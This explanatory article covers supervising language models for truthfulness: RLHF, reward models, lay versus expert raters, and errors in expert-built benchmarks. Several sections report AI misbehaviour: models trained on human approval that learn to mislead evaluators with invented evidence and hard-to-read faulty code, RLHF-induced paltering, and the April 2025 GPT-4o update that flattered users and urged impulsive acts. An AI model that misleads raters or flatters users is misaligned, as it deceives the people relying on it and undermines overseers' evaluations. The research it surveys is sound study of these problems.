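# Using expert feedback and varied sources to supervise the truthfulness of AI models

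## What does it mean to supervise an AI model for truthfulness?

Supervising an AI model for truthfulness means training or testing it with judgements about whether its statements are true. The models discussed here are language models, programs that produce text and that people now consult about medicine, law, engineering and most other subjects. Developers tune these models on human judgements of their answers, often made by paid contractors or ordinary users. These people can tell whether an answer is clear and polite but usually cannot tell whether a drug dose in it is right. One proposed remedy gives more weight to experts, meaning people with training or a record of work in the relevant field. It also draws on several independent sources, so that the model does not adopt the mistakes of any single group.

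### How human judgements enter training

Training begins with pretraining. Developers feed the model text from the web, books, code and documents, and adjust the model to get better at predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one). The result is a base model, which continues text and does little else. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives an example in which Llama 3.1 405B, a large base model, received the opening of a sentence about who was US president in 2006. It supplied George W. Bush's name and then kept generating text about the governor of Florida, John McCain and an executive order on faith-based organizations. In *Lecture 1* of the accompanying course, Lambert puts the amount of pretraining text at 5 to 50 trillion tokens or more.

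A base model learns a great deal of correct information from human writing, much of which is true, but it also learns popular errors. *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) reported that GPT-3, a leading model of the time, answered that smashing a mirror brings seven years of bad luck and that humans typically use 10% of their brain. The paper argued that making a model bigger would not by itself fix this, since a bigger model trained on the same objective would imitate its human sources more closely, including their errors.

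Human judgement comes in after pretraining. The method that became standard is the one used to train OpenAI's InstructGPT model. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired about 40 contractors for this work, which they describe in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. The method has three steps.

1. Contractors wrote demonstrations, that is, good answers to sample prompts, and the developers fine-tuned the model to imitate them. This set had about 13,000 prompts.
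2. Contractors ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to the same prompt, for about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of four answers contains six preference comparisons, and a ranking of nine contains 36. From these the developers trained a reward model, a second model that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number predicting how well raters would like it.
3. The language model then answered about 31,000 prompts that carried no human labels. The reward model scored each answer, and an algorithm adjusted the language model towards higher scores. A penalty on drifting too far from the step-one model limited how far it could exploit quirks in the scoring.

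This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. In the third and last step, the reward model replaces the raters, so an error that raters tend to miss in step two can receive a high score many thousands of times.

Training methods have changed since 2022. Lambert describes preference training as one part of a longer process that also includes reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which uses tasks that can be checked automatically, such as maths problems with known answers. Some developers skip the separate reward model and train the language model directly on the comparisons. Much of the "human" feedback now comes from other AI models, though according to Lambert, in *Preference Data*, nobody outside the companies knows the balance of human and AI feedback for the latest systems. Automatic checks do test whether an answer is true, but few questions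 about drug interactions or contract law have one, so training on those questions still depends on somebody's judgement of the answer.

### What the reward measures

The most common kind of reward model rests on a formula for paired comparisons that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Let $x$ be a prompt, $A$ and $B$ two answers to it, and $r(x,A)$ and $r(x,B)$ their rewards. The probability that a rater prefers $A$ is

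$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,A)}}{e^{r(x,A)} + e^{r(x,B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,A) - r(x,B))}}$$

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the difference in rewards. The probability is one half when the rewards are equal and approaches 1 as the reward for $A$ increases relative to the other reward.

Suppose the prompt asks for the dose of a drug. Answer $A$ is confident and well laid out but wrong, and answer $B$ is terse but right. If $A$ has a reward of 2 and $B$ a reward of 1, the difference is 1, and the formula gives a probability of $1/(1+e^{-1})$, or about 0.73, that a rater chooses $A$. Training does the reverse, finding the rewards that make the raters' actual choices most probable. If 73 of 100 raters chose $A$, the best-fitting reward for the wrong answer is higher than the reward for the right one by $\ln(0.73/0.27)$, or about 1.

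No term in the formula stands for truth. If we exchanged the two doses, so that $A$ became the correct answer, but kept the raters' choices the same, the fitted gap would not change. The scale also has no zero point that could separate true from false, because, as Lambert points out in *Reward Modeling*, only differences between rewards count, and adding a constant to every reward changes nothing. A winning answer may also be incorrect, since Lambert notes that the chosen answer is often just better than the alternatives shown, all of which may be wrong.

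A single comparison records which answer a rater preferred, but not why. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, treat the reward as a hidden quantity inferred from noisy raters who differ from one another. In their running example, which comes from real data, a user asked who the South African president is. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions change and that it is worth checking recent sources. The rater preferred the second answer, which was accurate, but may have done so because they knew it was accurate, liked the fuller sentence or approved of the caution. A reward model fitted to many such labels could learn to reward any of these.

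Raters' judgments depend partly on their instructions. Ouyang and colleagues told contractors to prioritise helpfulness when labelling training data, and to prioritise truthfulness and harmlessness only in the final evaluation. They generally told contractors to skip items that needed expertise the contractors lacked, which keeps out bad labels but leaves few labels on specialised questions. To save money, they had only one contractor judge most comparisons. Their model, InstructGPT, still made things up less often than GPT-3 (21% of the time against 41%) on tasks where the answer should contain only information from the prompt, such as summaries. A rater can check these answers against the prompt without outside knowledge, so the result is weak evidence about truthfulness on specialised questions. Ouyang and colleagues also noticed that the model hedged on simple questions, and suspected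 that this came partly from their instruction to reward epistemic humility.

Developers can instead train an outcome reward model on answers labeled "correct" or "incorrect", and it outputs an estimated probability that an answer is correct. Other variants keep the Bradley–Terry formula but add terms for individual raters, so that more reliable raters count for more. In each case, training supervises truthfulness only through the labels, and only to the extent that they are correct.

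### Truthfulness, honesty and calibration

Evans and colleagues call an AI system truthful if it states only things that are true, and honest if it states only things it believes. A system that sincerely repeats a mistake from its training text is therefore honest but untruthful. If a system states something it believes is false and the statement happens to be true, it is being dishonest, even though it is truthful on that occasion.

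We can check a statement's truthfulness by comparing it with the world, but checking its honesty requires comparing it with the system's beliefs, and it is unclear what those are or how to read them. Ouyang and colleagues measured truthfulness for this reason. Evans and colleagues also worry that if training rewards a falsehood and penalises only insincerity, a system can satisfy both demands by coming to believe the falsehood. The distinction matters in practice for expert supervision, because a pharmacist can judge whether a statement about a dose is true without access to the inside of the model.

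A system's stated confidence is calibrated if, for example, about 80% of the statements it gives a probability of 80% are true. A calibrated system can still know very little. If it rains on 30% of days in a town, a forecaster who announces a 30% chance of rain there every day is perfectly calibrated.

A model can also avoid every falsehood by stating nothing, so any measure of truthfulness needs a measure of usefulness beside it. The usual measure of truthfulness is factual accuracy, the share of a model's checkable claims that are true. It can also be gamed, because an answer padded with obvious truths scores higher than a short one with the same single error.

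### What experts can contribute

An expert can supply labels in several forms, which differ in how much they cost and how much they convey.

- A demonstration is an answer the expert writes for the model to imitate. It carries the most content and takes the most time, and Liu and colleagues observe that people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one.
- A comparison is quick and conveys little. Even where raters mark how strongly they prefer one answer, on a scale of eight points for instance, developers have commonly reduced the mark to a plain win or loss before training on it.
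- With a correction, the expert marks the false passage or rewrites it. The model gets a more exact signal, at the price of a more complicated way of collecting and using the data.
- A rubric is a checklist of criteria with points attached. An expert writes it once for a question, and a person or an AI grader can then apply it to any number of answers.
- In an audit the expert examines a sample of answers from a finished system and reports how often they are false. The audit changes nothing in the model by itself, and it can need a large sample. If one input in a thousand produces a falsehood, Evans and colleagues point out, an estimate of the rate takes thousands of inputs at minimum.

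Evans and colleagues, most of them then at the University of Oxford, made three proposals in 2021 for using such input, and later work on the subject returns to all of them. One is for reinforcement learning to replace quick reactions with the verdicts of people who check each statement carefully against clear criteria, such as scientific accuracy. Quick reactions are cheaper and more plentiful, so a developer might mix the two. The checkers can still pass a false statement, out of malice or because the statement is complex. They also need at least as much expertise in the topic as the system has. Penalising claims they cannot verify would discourage true statements that go beyond their knowledge, while accepting such claims would let the system state falsehoods.

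Another proposal is for developers to give more weight in training to textbooks, academic papers, legal texts and discussions among scientists, and less to unreliable material. Alternatively, they could train the system to look facts up in reliable sources rather than produce them from memory, which would leave much of the work of ensuring accuracy to whoever builds those sources.

The last proposal is to pool the judgments of many AI evaluators, each trained by a different developer to imitate human supervisors, using different designs, objectives and data. Pooling would tend to cancel out biases peculiar to one evaluator, but not errors they all share. Evans and colleagues argued for these measures on general grounds and did not test them.

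### When a label is evidence

How much an expert's label should count depends on what the label is for. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) distinguishes three accounts of what a rater does and finds all three in published work, where developers usually don't say which one they had in mind.

On the first account, extension, raters apply the designers' own judgement to cases the designers have no time for, so a designer who disagrees with a rater has no reason to give way. Ouyang and colleagues worked this way. They wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences as researchers, and they favoured contractors who agreed with them. On the second account, a rater's label is evidence of something independent of the designers, which may be a fact about the world or about what a community thinks, so ignoring the label would be irrational. On the third, raters have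 authority because they are a representative sample of the public, acting as a sort of small legislature. Their choice counts whether or not they have found a correct answer.

Each account calls for different raters.

| What the label does | Who should give it | Coyne's example |
|---|---|---|
| Extends the designers' judgement | People who reproduce the designers' views | Should the model sound excited or neutral? |
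| Gives evidence about a fact | People with expertise in the domain | Is the stated medication dosage correct? |
| Gives evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or people who know those views well | Is it offensive to reproduce offensive words from popular music? |
| Exercises authority | A random, representative group | Should the model say who won the 2020 US election, or decline to answer? |

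The case for experts is strongest in the second row. A dosage is right or wrong regardless of what anyone prefers, so a label about it is only as reliable as the rater. More raters cannot make up for a lack of knowledge. Coyne refers to Condorcet's jury theorem, which says that a majority of independent judges does better than one judge if each is right more often than not. Three judges who are each right 70% of the time reach a correct majority 78% of the time. If a common misconception misleads the judges so that each is right only 40% of the time, a majority of three is right 35% of the time, and adding more judges like them lowers that figure further.

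Expertise counts for less in the other rows. A cardiologist, for example, has no special standing to decide whether an answer should sound warm. On questions of authority, the raters' verdict carries weight because they represent the public, and choosing them for their expertise would make them less representative. This holds even when a question involves a fact, as the election example does. Coyne still assigns it to the public because the raters have to decide whether the model should speak or decline.

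Most answers contain more than facts. A reply about a drug, for example, contains a dose, a tone and a decision about whether to give such advice at all. An expert who prefers one such reply to another may be responding to any of the three, so asking experts which reply is better does not guarantee evidence about facts. Coyne recommends splitting the task into separate dimensions, each with its own raters and instructions. Raters for the factual part could be asked whether the output is true, given what they know. This scheme takes more computing, and it does not settle how to weigh accuracy against tone when the two conflict. Coyne replies that a single overall preference already contains such a weighting, but leaves it unstated.

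If labels are evidence, it matters whether they are independent of one another, and varied sources can help make them so. "Varied sources" can mean different kinds of judges, such as specialists from several fields, lay raters and AI graders. It can also mean different bodies of evidence, such as textbooks, trial results, databases and measurements, which a judge consults or a model retrieves. A group can have one kind of variety without the other. Five cardiologists who all rely on the same treatment guideline are likely to agree on the same wrong answer if the guideline is out of date. A single cardiologist who also looks at recent trial data might notice the error, but has no other judge to catch their own mistakes.

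## Why do lay preferences reward false answers?

Lay raters reward false answers mostly because checking a claim takes much longer than forming an impression of it. To check the drug dose in an answer, a rater has to find a reliable source, understand it and work out whether it applies to the patient in the question. The same rater can see within seconds that the answer is fluent, detailed and confidently worded. Relying on those qualities is not foolish, because in people they often go with knowledge, but a language model can produce them whether or not its answer is correct.

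Training then exaggerates raters' preference for confident answers. Suppose that every comparison pairs a correct answer with an incorrect one, and that the more confident answer is correct half the time, so confidence carries no information about truth. Raters check the facts in 30% of comparisons and choose the correct answer when they do. Otherwise they choose the more confident one. The correct answer then wins 65% of comparisons, but the more confident answer wins 85%. A reward model that can't distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones will learn only to reward confidence. Even for a reward model that can, confidence predicts the raters' choices better than correctness does. The language model can also sound confident on every question, but it can answer correctly only when it has learned the answer or can work it out. Reinforcement learning may therefore make it far more confident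 and only a little more accurate.

Models learn falsehoods from their training text as well as from raters. TruthfulQA, a test that Lin, Hilton and Evans published in 2021, measures how often models repeat popular misconceptions. It has 817 questions that some people would answer wrongly because they hold such a misconception. The best model they tried gave truthful answers to 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for a human, and the largest models tended to do worst. Those models are long out of date, but the misconceptions still matter for lay preferences, because a rater who shares one will see no reason to check and will mark the true answer down.

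### How an assertive tone hides errors

*Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) measured how much factual errors affect raters' scores. One group of crowdworkers scored news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important. Another group checked each answer for ten kinds of error. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall score most, while factual errors lowered it much less. The crowdworkers also agreed less about factual errors (0.64 on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement) than about refusals (0.94), which are easy to spot.

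In a second experiment, the researchers added a hidden instruction that made the models answer either cautiously or authoritatively. Crowdworkers marked the errors again, and the researchers carefully checked some of the answers themselves. The table leaves out refusals.

| Style of answer | Factual errors, according to crowdworkers | Factual errors, according to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| No added instruction | 4.3% of answers | 20.3% of answers |
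| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

By the researchers' count, assertive answers contained errors about twice as often as cautious ones, but the crowdworkers reported errors in the assertive answers less than a third as often. The cautious answers probably had fewer errors partly because they were shorter and made fewer claims.

The right-hand column is only a rough estimate, because the researchers checked 300 answers, about 60 for each of five styles, and they knew what they were testing. The crowdworkers' low figures are easier to trust, and their pay helps to explain them. Crowdworkers had to look for seven kinds of error in both answers of each pair, and the instructions told them to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. But they earned 60p a pair, which pays for less than three minutes at the study's median rate of just over £13 an hour.

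Assertive answers also got higher scores for overall quality, with a correlation of 0.68. Better answers may sound more assured, so this correlation does not show that assertiveness raises scores. Llama 2 13B, a model trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than other models with the same quality score. The models differed in other ways too, and Hosking and colleagues call this evidence preliminary.

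### Training for approval

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) ran a more direct test in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained two small models on human approval, using two tasks, to see whether the models' answers became more correct or only more convincing.

- **Questions about stories.** The model chose between two answers to a question about a long text, about 5,000 tokens on average, and argued for its choice. The evaluators were 35 freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. They had the text in front of them and three minutes to decide which answer was right.
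- **Programming.** The model wrote a program to solve a set problem. Ten computing and engineering students, all experienced in Python, had ten minutes to decide whether it worked, and could run tests of their own.

Both groups earned more for correct judgements. The researchers tried two reward models for the stories. One had learned from people's verdicts on arguments of this kind, and the other from the general preferences of visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers. The researchers rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests, because they had noticed that evaluators mostly relied on a few simple tests.

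| Task and source of reward | Change in approval after training | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, general preferences | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Stories, verdicts on similar arguments | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three. The evaluators spent slightly longer on the programs written after training and ran slightly more tests, so they had not become careless. When defending a wrong answer about the stories, the trained model invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less often. Its faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test the evaluators wrote.

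The researchers also trained models with a reward for being correct. Correctness then rose, while approval rose only slightly or fell. On the story task, these models were not rewarded for explaining their answers well, and evaluators often said they were unsure.

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) later examined the story experiment's code and found serious problems. The software had cut each story to fewer than 500 tokens during training, which by their estimate left 86–88% of the questions impossible to answer from what the model received. The reward models received none of the story. The language model therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, and the reward models could only favour arguments that sounded correct.

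Chandna and colleagues reran the version based on general preferences. They used a newer model, let it reason step by step, and gave it and the reward model enough of the story. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original it had stayed at about 50%, the level of guessing. When they cut the stories again but kept the newer model, accuracy hardly rose above guessing. They did not repeat the human evaluation or retrain a model on the other two settings. They also found that the software had cut off about a third of the problems in the programming task, which may have affected those results.

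Wen and colleagues defend their design in a reply printed with *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a longer version of the critique. They say that cutting off long texts is common in training, and that they deliberately withheld the story from the reward model because real raters have no time to check long documents. Their critics answer that the original paper never mentioned these choices and presented its set-up as ordinary practice, but they accept the general point that training on human approval gives a model an incentive to mislead.

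The rerun suggests that whether a reward favors accurate answers depends largely on whether its source has access to the evidence. Given the story, a reward model built from ordinary people's preferences raised accuracy by 23 points. Without the story, the reward went to persuasive arguments. A lay rater judging an answer about drug interactions is closer to the second situation, because the rater has not read the medical literature that contains the evidence.

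Another experiment, *Machine Bullshit* (2025), found that training for approval can make answers more misleading without making them plainly false. RLHF raised the share of answers with a perfect rating to more than 80%. On the Marketplace benchmark, it also increased empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and paltering (misleading someone with literally true statements). A rater who checked a paltering answer sentence by sentence might find nothing false in it.

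### Lay judgements of medical answers

Medicine is a good test of lay judgement because people often ask AI models about their health, and their judgements of the answers can be compared with doctors'. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3 answer 150 questions that patients had asked doctors on a website. Four physicians rated the answers for accuracy. The researchers then showed 96 members of the public a mixture of AI answers and doctors' answers, without telling them who had written which.

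The participants called 95% of the more accurate AI answers valid, compared with 87% of the less accurate ones and 81% of the doctors' answers. Only the difference between the more accurate AI answers and the doctors' answers was statistically significant. Participants also found both kinds of AI answers easier to understand than the doctors' answers, and said they would be about as likely to follow the less accurate AI answers as the doctors' advice.

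Some of the answers labelled inaccurate may have been acceptable, because an answer got that label if most of the physicians rated it "maybe" or worse. Expert labels can also be biased. The physicians knew that they were rating AI answers, and in a follow-up, Shekar and colleagues found that physicians marked AI answers down when they knew the source, but rated them about the same as doctors' answers when they did not.

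A more recent study found the public harder to mislead. Denecke and Gabarron (2026), in *But it sounded confident*, showed 115 people 15 pieces of chatbot advice about common complaints, five of them inaccurate. Each accurate piece was judged accurate by 62% to 87% of participants, and each inaccurate piece by 11% to 36%. Inaccurate advice lowered trust by about two points on a seven-point scale. Whether the advice sounded confident or tentative seemed to matter little.

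The kind of error may explain much of the difference between the two studies. Only 11% of participants accepted the advice that heartburn is never dangerous and can be ignored, a claim many people can reject without medical training. The most widely accepted error, at 36%, was a suggestion that a headache with disturbed vision was probably eye strain or dehydration. That explanation is plausible, and people would need to know what else can cause those symptoms to see the danger.

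Denecke and Gabarron decided which advice was accurate without asking a clinician. They also did not vary tone separately from accuracy, so their study is weak evidence against the effect of tone that Hosking and colleagues found. Lay readers may well catch errors that conflict with common knowledge and miss those that only a specialist would notice.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, which then had about 500 million weekly users. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning that its answers were aimed too much at pleasing users. They flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. On the night of Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the model's instructions to limit the damage, and the next day it began restoring the previous version.

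In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback, which led to answers that were "overly supportive but disingenuous". It promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction, let more of them test models before release and refine its training methods.

OpenAI gave more detail on 2 May, in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). In reinforcement learning, it combines several reward signals for such things as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believed that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, had together weakened the main signal that kept sycophancy in check. It called this an early assessment, so the buttons may not have been the only cause. *How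 RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) sets out conditions under which such a process can occur, with bias in people's preferences biasing the reward and then changing the model's behaviour.

OpenAI had some warning before the release. Its automated tests looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version in a comparison with the old one seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers, however, said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They had not named sycophancy as the problem, and OpenAI's pre-release checks did not test for it. Despite the testers' concerns, OpenAI released the update because users had responded well, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

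The company then promised to add tests for sycophancy and to give hands-on testing more weight in release decisions. It also said that hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems could now block a release, even if user tests looked good. Until then, it had used its tests for hallucination and deception more to track progress than to block releases.

OpenAI thus counted users' approval twice, as a reward in training and as a reason to release the model. The second use could not correct the first, because people who enjoy agreement will probably reward it both times. The testers' judgement was more independent, but OpenAI gave it less weight. They were experienced designers of AI models, with no stated expertise in medicine or law. Their warning is a reason to listen to people who know how a model should behave, but it does not show that specialists would have made the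 model more factually accurate. OpenAI gives no figures on factual accuracy in either of its accounts.

Flattery and factual error overlap when a user believes something false and the model agrees. But a model can praise a poor business plan without saying anything a fact-checker could mark as false, and it can give a wrong dose to someone who had no opinion about it. Sycophancy may also be most common where there are few facts to check. Anthropic reported sycophantic behaviour in 9% of conversations in which people asked its model Claude for personal guidance, according to a passage quoted in May 2026 by Willison, a software developer who writes about AI. The figure was 25% for conversations about relationships and 38% for those about spirituality. Correcting facts would do little to reduce sycophancy in many of those conversations, and a model trained never to flatter could still repeat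 errors from its training text.

### What lay preferences are good evidence of

Most answers are for non-experts, who know best whether they have understood them. A correct answer that a patient cannot follow may be of little use. Participants in Shekar and colleagues' study found the doctors' answers harder to understand than the AI's, and that judgement deserves weight. A 2026 systematic review, *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication*, found that people often judged AI answers more complete, informative or helpful than physicians' answers. It concluded that AI help tends to make communication clearer, provided the information is accurate. Developers can also learn something from ChatGPT's feedback buttons, since OpenAI observes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

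Experts may also overestimate how useful a correct answer will be. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) asked 1,298 people in the UK to work through medical scenarios, some with the help of a chatbot. Language models now do extremely well in medical licensing exams, yet the researchers concluded that people were better off using online searches or their own judgement. A developer who consulted only physicians could easily miss that problem.

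Lay people can sometimes tell clarity from truth. In *Patients' perception towards large language models in otorhinolaryngology, head and neck surgery*, a 2026 single-centre survey, patients gave chatbots' answers to health questions a median score of 5 for being understandable and 4 for medical accuracy. But they were rating chatbots in general, and it is harder to separate the two qualities when judging a particular answer.

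Even if a developer splits the task into separate questions, as Coyne recommends, a rater's answer to one may affect their answer to another. To check that crowdworkers were paying attention, Hosking and colleagues included some answers that belonged to a different prompt. These answers were irrelevant but no less factual than the rest, and the instructions said to judge facts regardless of the request. The crowdworkers still reported more factual errors in them. Raters' overall impression of an answer may therefore affect how they judge its facts, and they may report fewer errors in an answer that is clear and friendly.

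## Do experts judge accuracy better than lay raters?

Experts usually judge accuracy better than lay raters, but they still miss errors. Their advantage shrinks when a question is outside their specialty or they have no time to check the answer. A developer who pays for experts needs to know how often their judgements are right.

### Finding planted errors

One way to test raters is to plant errors in answers and see who notices. Wu and Aji (2023), in *Style Over Substance*, did this with 40 general questions, such as how to deal with stress, and excluded mathematics, coding and other questions that need special knowledge. GPT-4, then a leading model, wrote twelve answers to each question, six of about 100 words and six of about 50. At each length, one answer was correct, three contained factual errors of varying number and seriousness, and two had only spelling or grammar mistakes. Wu and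 Aji checked the answers and edited those that did not follow the instructions given to GPT-4. The minor factual errors were mostly invented names and wrong numbers, such as advice to sleep for ten hours. One answer with major errors recommended drinking ten cups of coffee a day to reduce stress.

The lay raters were 377 US crowdworkers with good records on earlier tasks. Wu and Aji call the other 20 raters experts because each had at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country. Raters saw two answers side by side and picked the better one or declared a tie. In one version of the task, they judged accuracy, helpfulness and language separately.

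Wu and Aji converted these choices into Elo ratings, a system that chess organisations use to rank players. Each kind of answer starts at 1,000 points and gains points by beating others. If answers $A$ and $B$ have ratings $R_A$ and $R_B$, the expected score of $A$ is

$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

where a win counts as 1 and a tie as one half. This is the Bradley–Terry formula on a different scale. The ratings for accuracy alone included these:

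| Kind of answer | Crowdworkers | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Long, correct | 1,056 | 1,180 |
| Short, correct | 963 | 1,040 |
| Long, about three minor errors | 1,036 | 1,044 |
| Short, about three major errors | 955 | 787 |

Crowdworkers rated short correct answers only 8 points above short answers with several major errors, which gives the correct answer an expected score of 0.51, barely above chance. The experts' gap was 253 points, which gives an expected score of 0.81. Yet the experts rated long answers with three minor errors as highly as short correct answers, even though they were judging only accuracy. Either they overlooked the small errors or the extra detail impressed them. The crowdworkers clearly preferred the long answers with minor errors to the short correct ones.

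The experts' ratings are rough, because they judged only 200 of the 5,280 comparisons and some kinds of answer came up just 28 times. Their qualification was a master's degree in an unspecified subject, so they may not have known the topics they were judging. The experiment therefore shows that well-educated readers, spending about two minutes on a comparison, caught errors that crowdworkers missed, but it does not show how much subject knowledge helps.

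### Questions that outsiders cannot look up

GPQA, a test that Rein and colleagues published in 2023, gives better evidence on that point. Specialists in biology, physics and chemistry wrote its 448 four-option questions and tried to make them impossible to solve with a search engine. Other specialists in the same field then attempted the questions, as did skilled people from outside it. Specialists who had a PhD in the field or were working towards one got 65% right, according to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026). That figure rises to 74% after discounting mistakes they identified in retrospect. The outsiders got 34%, despite spending an average of more than 30 minutes per question with unrestricted web access.

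Guessing at random among the four options would give 25%. If we assume that people either knew the answer or guessed, the outsiders knew about 12% of the answers and the specialists about 53%. On these questions, half an hour of searching was a poor substitute for training in the field. The gap is probably wider than it would be for everyday questions, because the questions were written to be hard for outsiders. A lay rater with half an hour and a search engine could check many ordinary claims about medicine or law.

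The outsiders may have struggled partly because they had trouble recognising reliable sources. *SuperGPQA* (2025), a test that covers 285 graduate disciplines, at first relied on crowdworkers to find credible sources of questions. This wasted a significant part of the project's early funding on unusable questions, so experts took over the job. *SuperGPQA* also found that exercise websites could be unreliable even when they described their answers as verified.

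GPQA's results for people are still valid, but the test is no longer very useful for measuring the limits of AI models. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* lists a score of 96.3% for GPT-6 Astra on Diamond, a subset of 198 questions. Vals AI has stopped running the test on new models, according to its *GPQA Diamond* page.

The Diamond subset also gives an idea of how far to trust an answer that specialists agree on. It contains only questions that two specialists answered correctly and most outsiders got wrong. *FindTheFlaws* (2025) had new specialists review the subset and marked seven of the 198 questions as unreliable because the new specialists disagreed with the question writers. For several of the seven, one of the original specialists had already expressed doubt. A rate of 3.5% is low for questions this hard, probably because two people had to work out each answer for themselves.

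### Errors in Humanity's Last Exam

Other expert-made answer keys have done much worse. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) is a set of 2,500 very hard questions from mathematics, the sciences and the humanities, assembled by the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI with specialist contributors. A question could enter only if leading models failed it. Expert reviewers then assessed it, but they did not have to verify the question writer's explanation in full if that would take more than five minutes.

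FutureHouse, an organisation that builds AI tools for scientific research, audited the 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. It ran its own literature-search agent on them and asked independent experts to assess the answers. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that peer-reviewed papers directly contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%. The remaining 20% depended on interpretation.

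One of the disputed questions asked for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, and the official answer was oganesson. The auditors objected that laboratories have made only five atoms of it, that it should in theory be a solid, and that published tables of the Earth's noble gases do not count it. Another question asked how long a single-dose ampule of medicine may be kept after it is opened in a sterile environment, and the official answer was one hour. The auditors, supported by an outside expert, read the pharmacy standard as allowing an hour for vials but requiring immediate use for ampules. Specialists can easily make this kind of mistake, and a lay rater would have almost no chance of noticing it.

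The rule for admitting questions probably raised the share of errors like these. Suppose specialists submit 1,000 questions, and 50 have a wrong official answer. If models solve 90% of the other 950, only 95 of those are admitted. Nearly all of the 50 faulty questions are admitted, because a model that gives the true answer appears to have failed. About 34% of the admitted questions would then have a wrong answer, even though the specialists were wrong only 5% of the time. The audit's 30% is therefore a poor estimate of how often experts err in general. A developer who collects only questions a model gets wrong, to train it on its weaknesses, would have the same problem.

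Phan and colleagues conducted their own review and replied in a revised version of their paper. Experts disagreed with 15.4% of the answers overall and with about 18% in biology, chemistry and health. Phan and colleagues regard such rates as normal for difficult tests and note that doctors also often disagree about complex health questions. They also showed that the rate depends on how disagreements are counted. If one dissenting expert is enough to flag a question, the 18% rises to 25%, which is close to FutureHouse's figure.

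Neither number is exactly an error rate, because a paper that contradicts an answer may be mistaken, and so may a reviewer who objects to one. But even by the makers' count, experts disputed nearly one in five answers in these subjects, and they did so after a public search for errors that ended in March 2025. According to Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* page, the makers removed every error that participants had correctly reported.

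A larger check followed in 2026. Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, reviewed all 2,500 questions. Outside experts judged each question, answer and explanation, several AI models attempted the question eight times, and a further group of experts made the decision. Where an item seemed repairable, two expert teams proposed corrections independently. The outcome was as follows:

| Result of the review | Questions |
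|---|---|
| Accepted without changes | 668 |
| Corrected and then accepted | 1,143 |
| Left as uncertain | 689 |

About half of the answers outside the accepted group were valid, so fewer than three quarters of all the answers were false. Many of the questions outside it had faults only in the explanation. Among the questions that failed the first check, reviewers found 38.2% of the answers in biology and medicine to be wrong, but in physics, engineering and the humanities they mostly could not decide.

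On the items where Zhai and colleagues corrected the question or the answer, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 14% to 52%, and other models gained 30 to 40 points. Many of the models' apparent errors were correct answers marked against a faulty key. Some of the gain may come from how items were selected, because the reviewers used the models' own answers to help decide which ones to check. The reviewers also worked at Alibaba, which makes AI models, though they left the final decisions to experts.

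According to Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* page, the Center for AI Safety spent a year cleaning up the exam's questions with internal checks and advice from outside experts. It then released a new version of HLE-Rolling, a continually updated edition of the exam, in September 2026.

### Reviews that miss errors

Expert review has been no more reliable in mathematics, even though a proof or calculation can settle the answer. FrontierMath is a set of several hundred problems that mathematicians wrote and vetted. When Epoch AI, the research group that runs it, had experts review a random sample a second time, they found that about one problem in 20 needed correction. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reports that in May 2026 an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The following month, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) announced an update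 that addressed errors in 42% of them.

The later figures may include faults that the earlier reviewers would not have counted, but the difference is too large for changed definitions alone to explain. A typical FrontierMath problem takes a researcher in the right branch of mathematics several hours to solve, and the hardest take days. A reviewer who reads a solution without redoing it can easily accept a false step. Low error rates from a quick expert review are therefore weak evidence that the labels are accurate.

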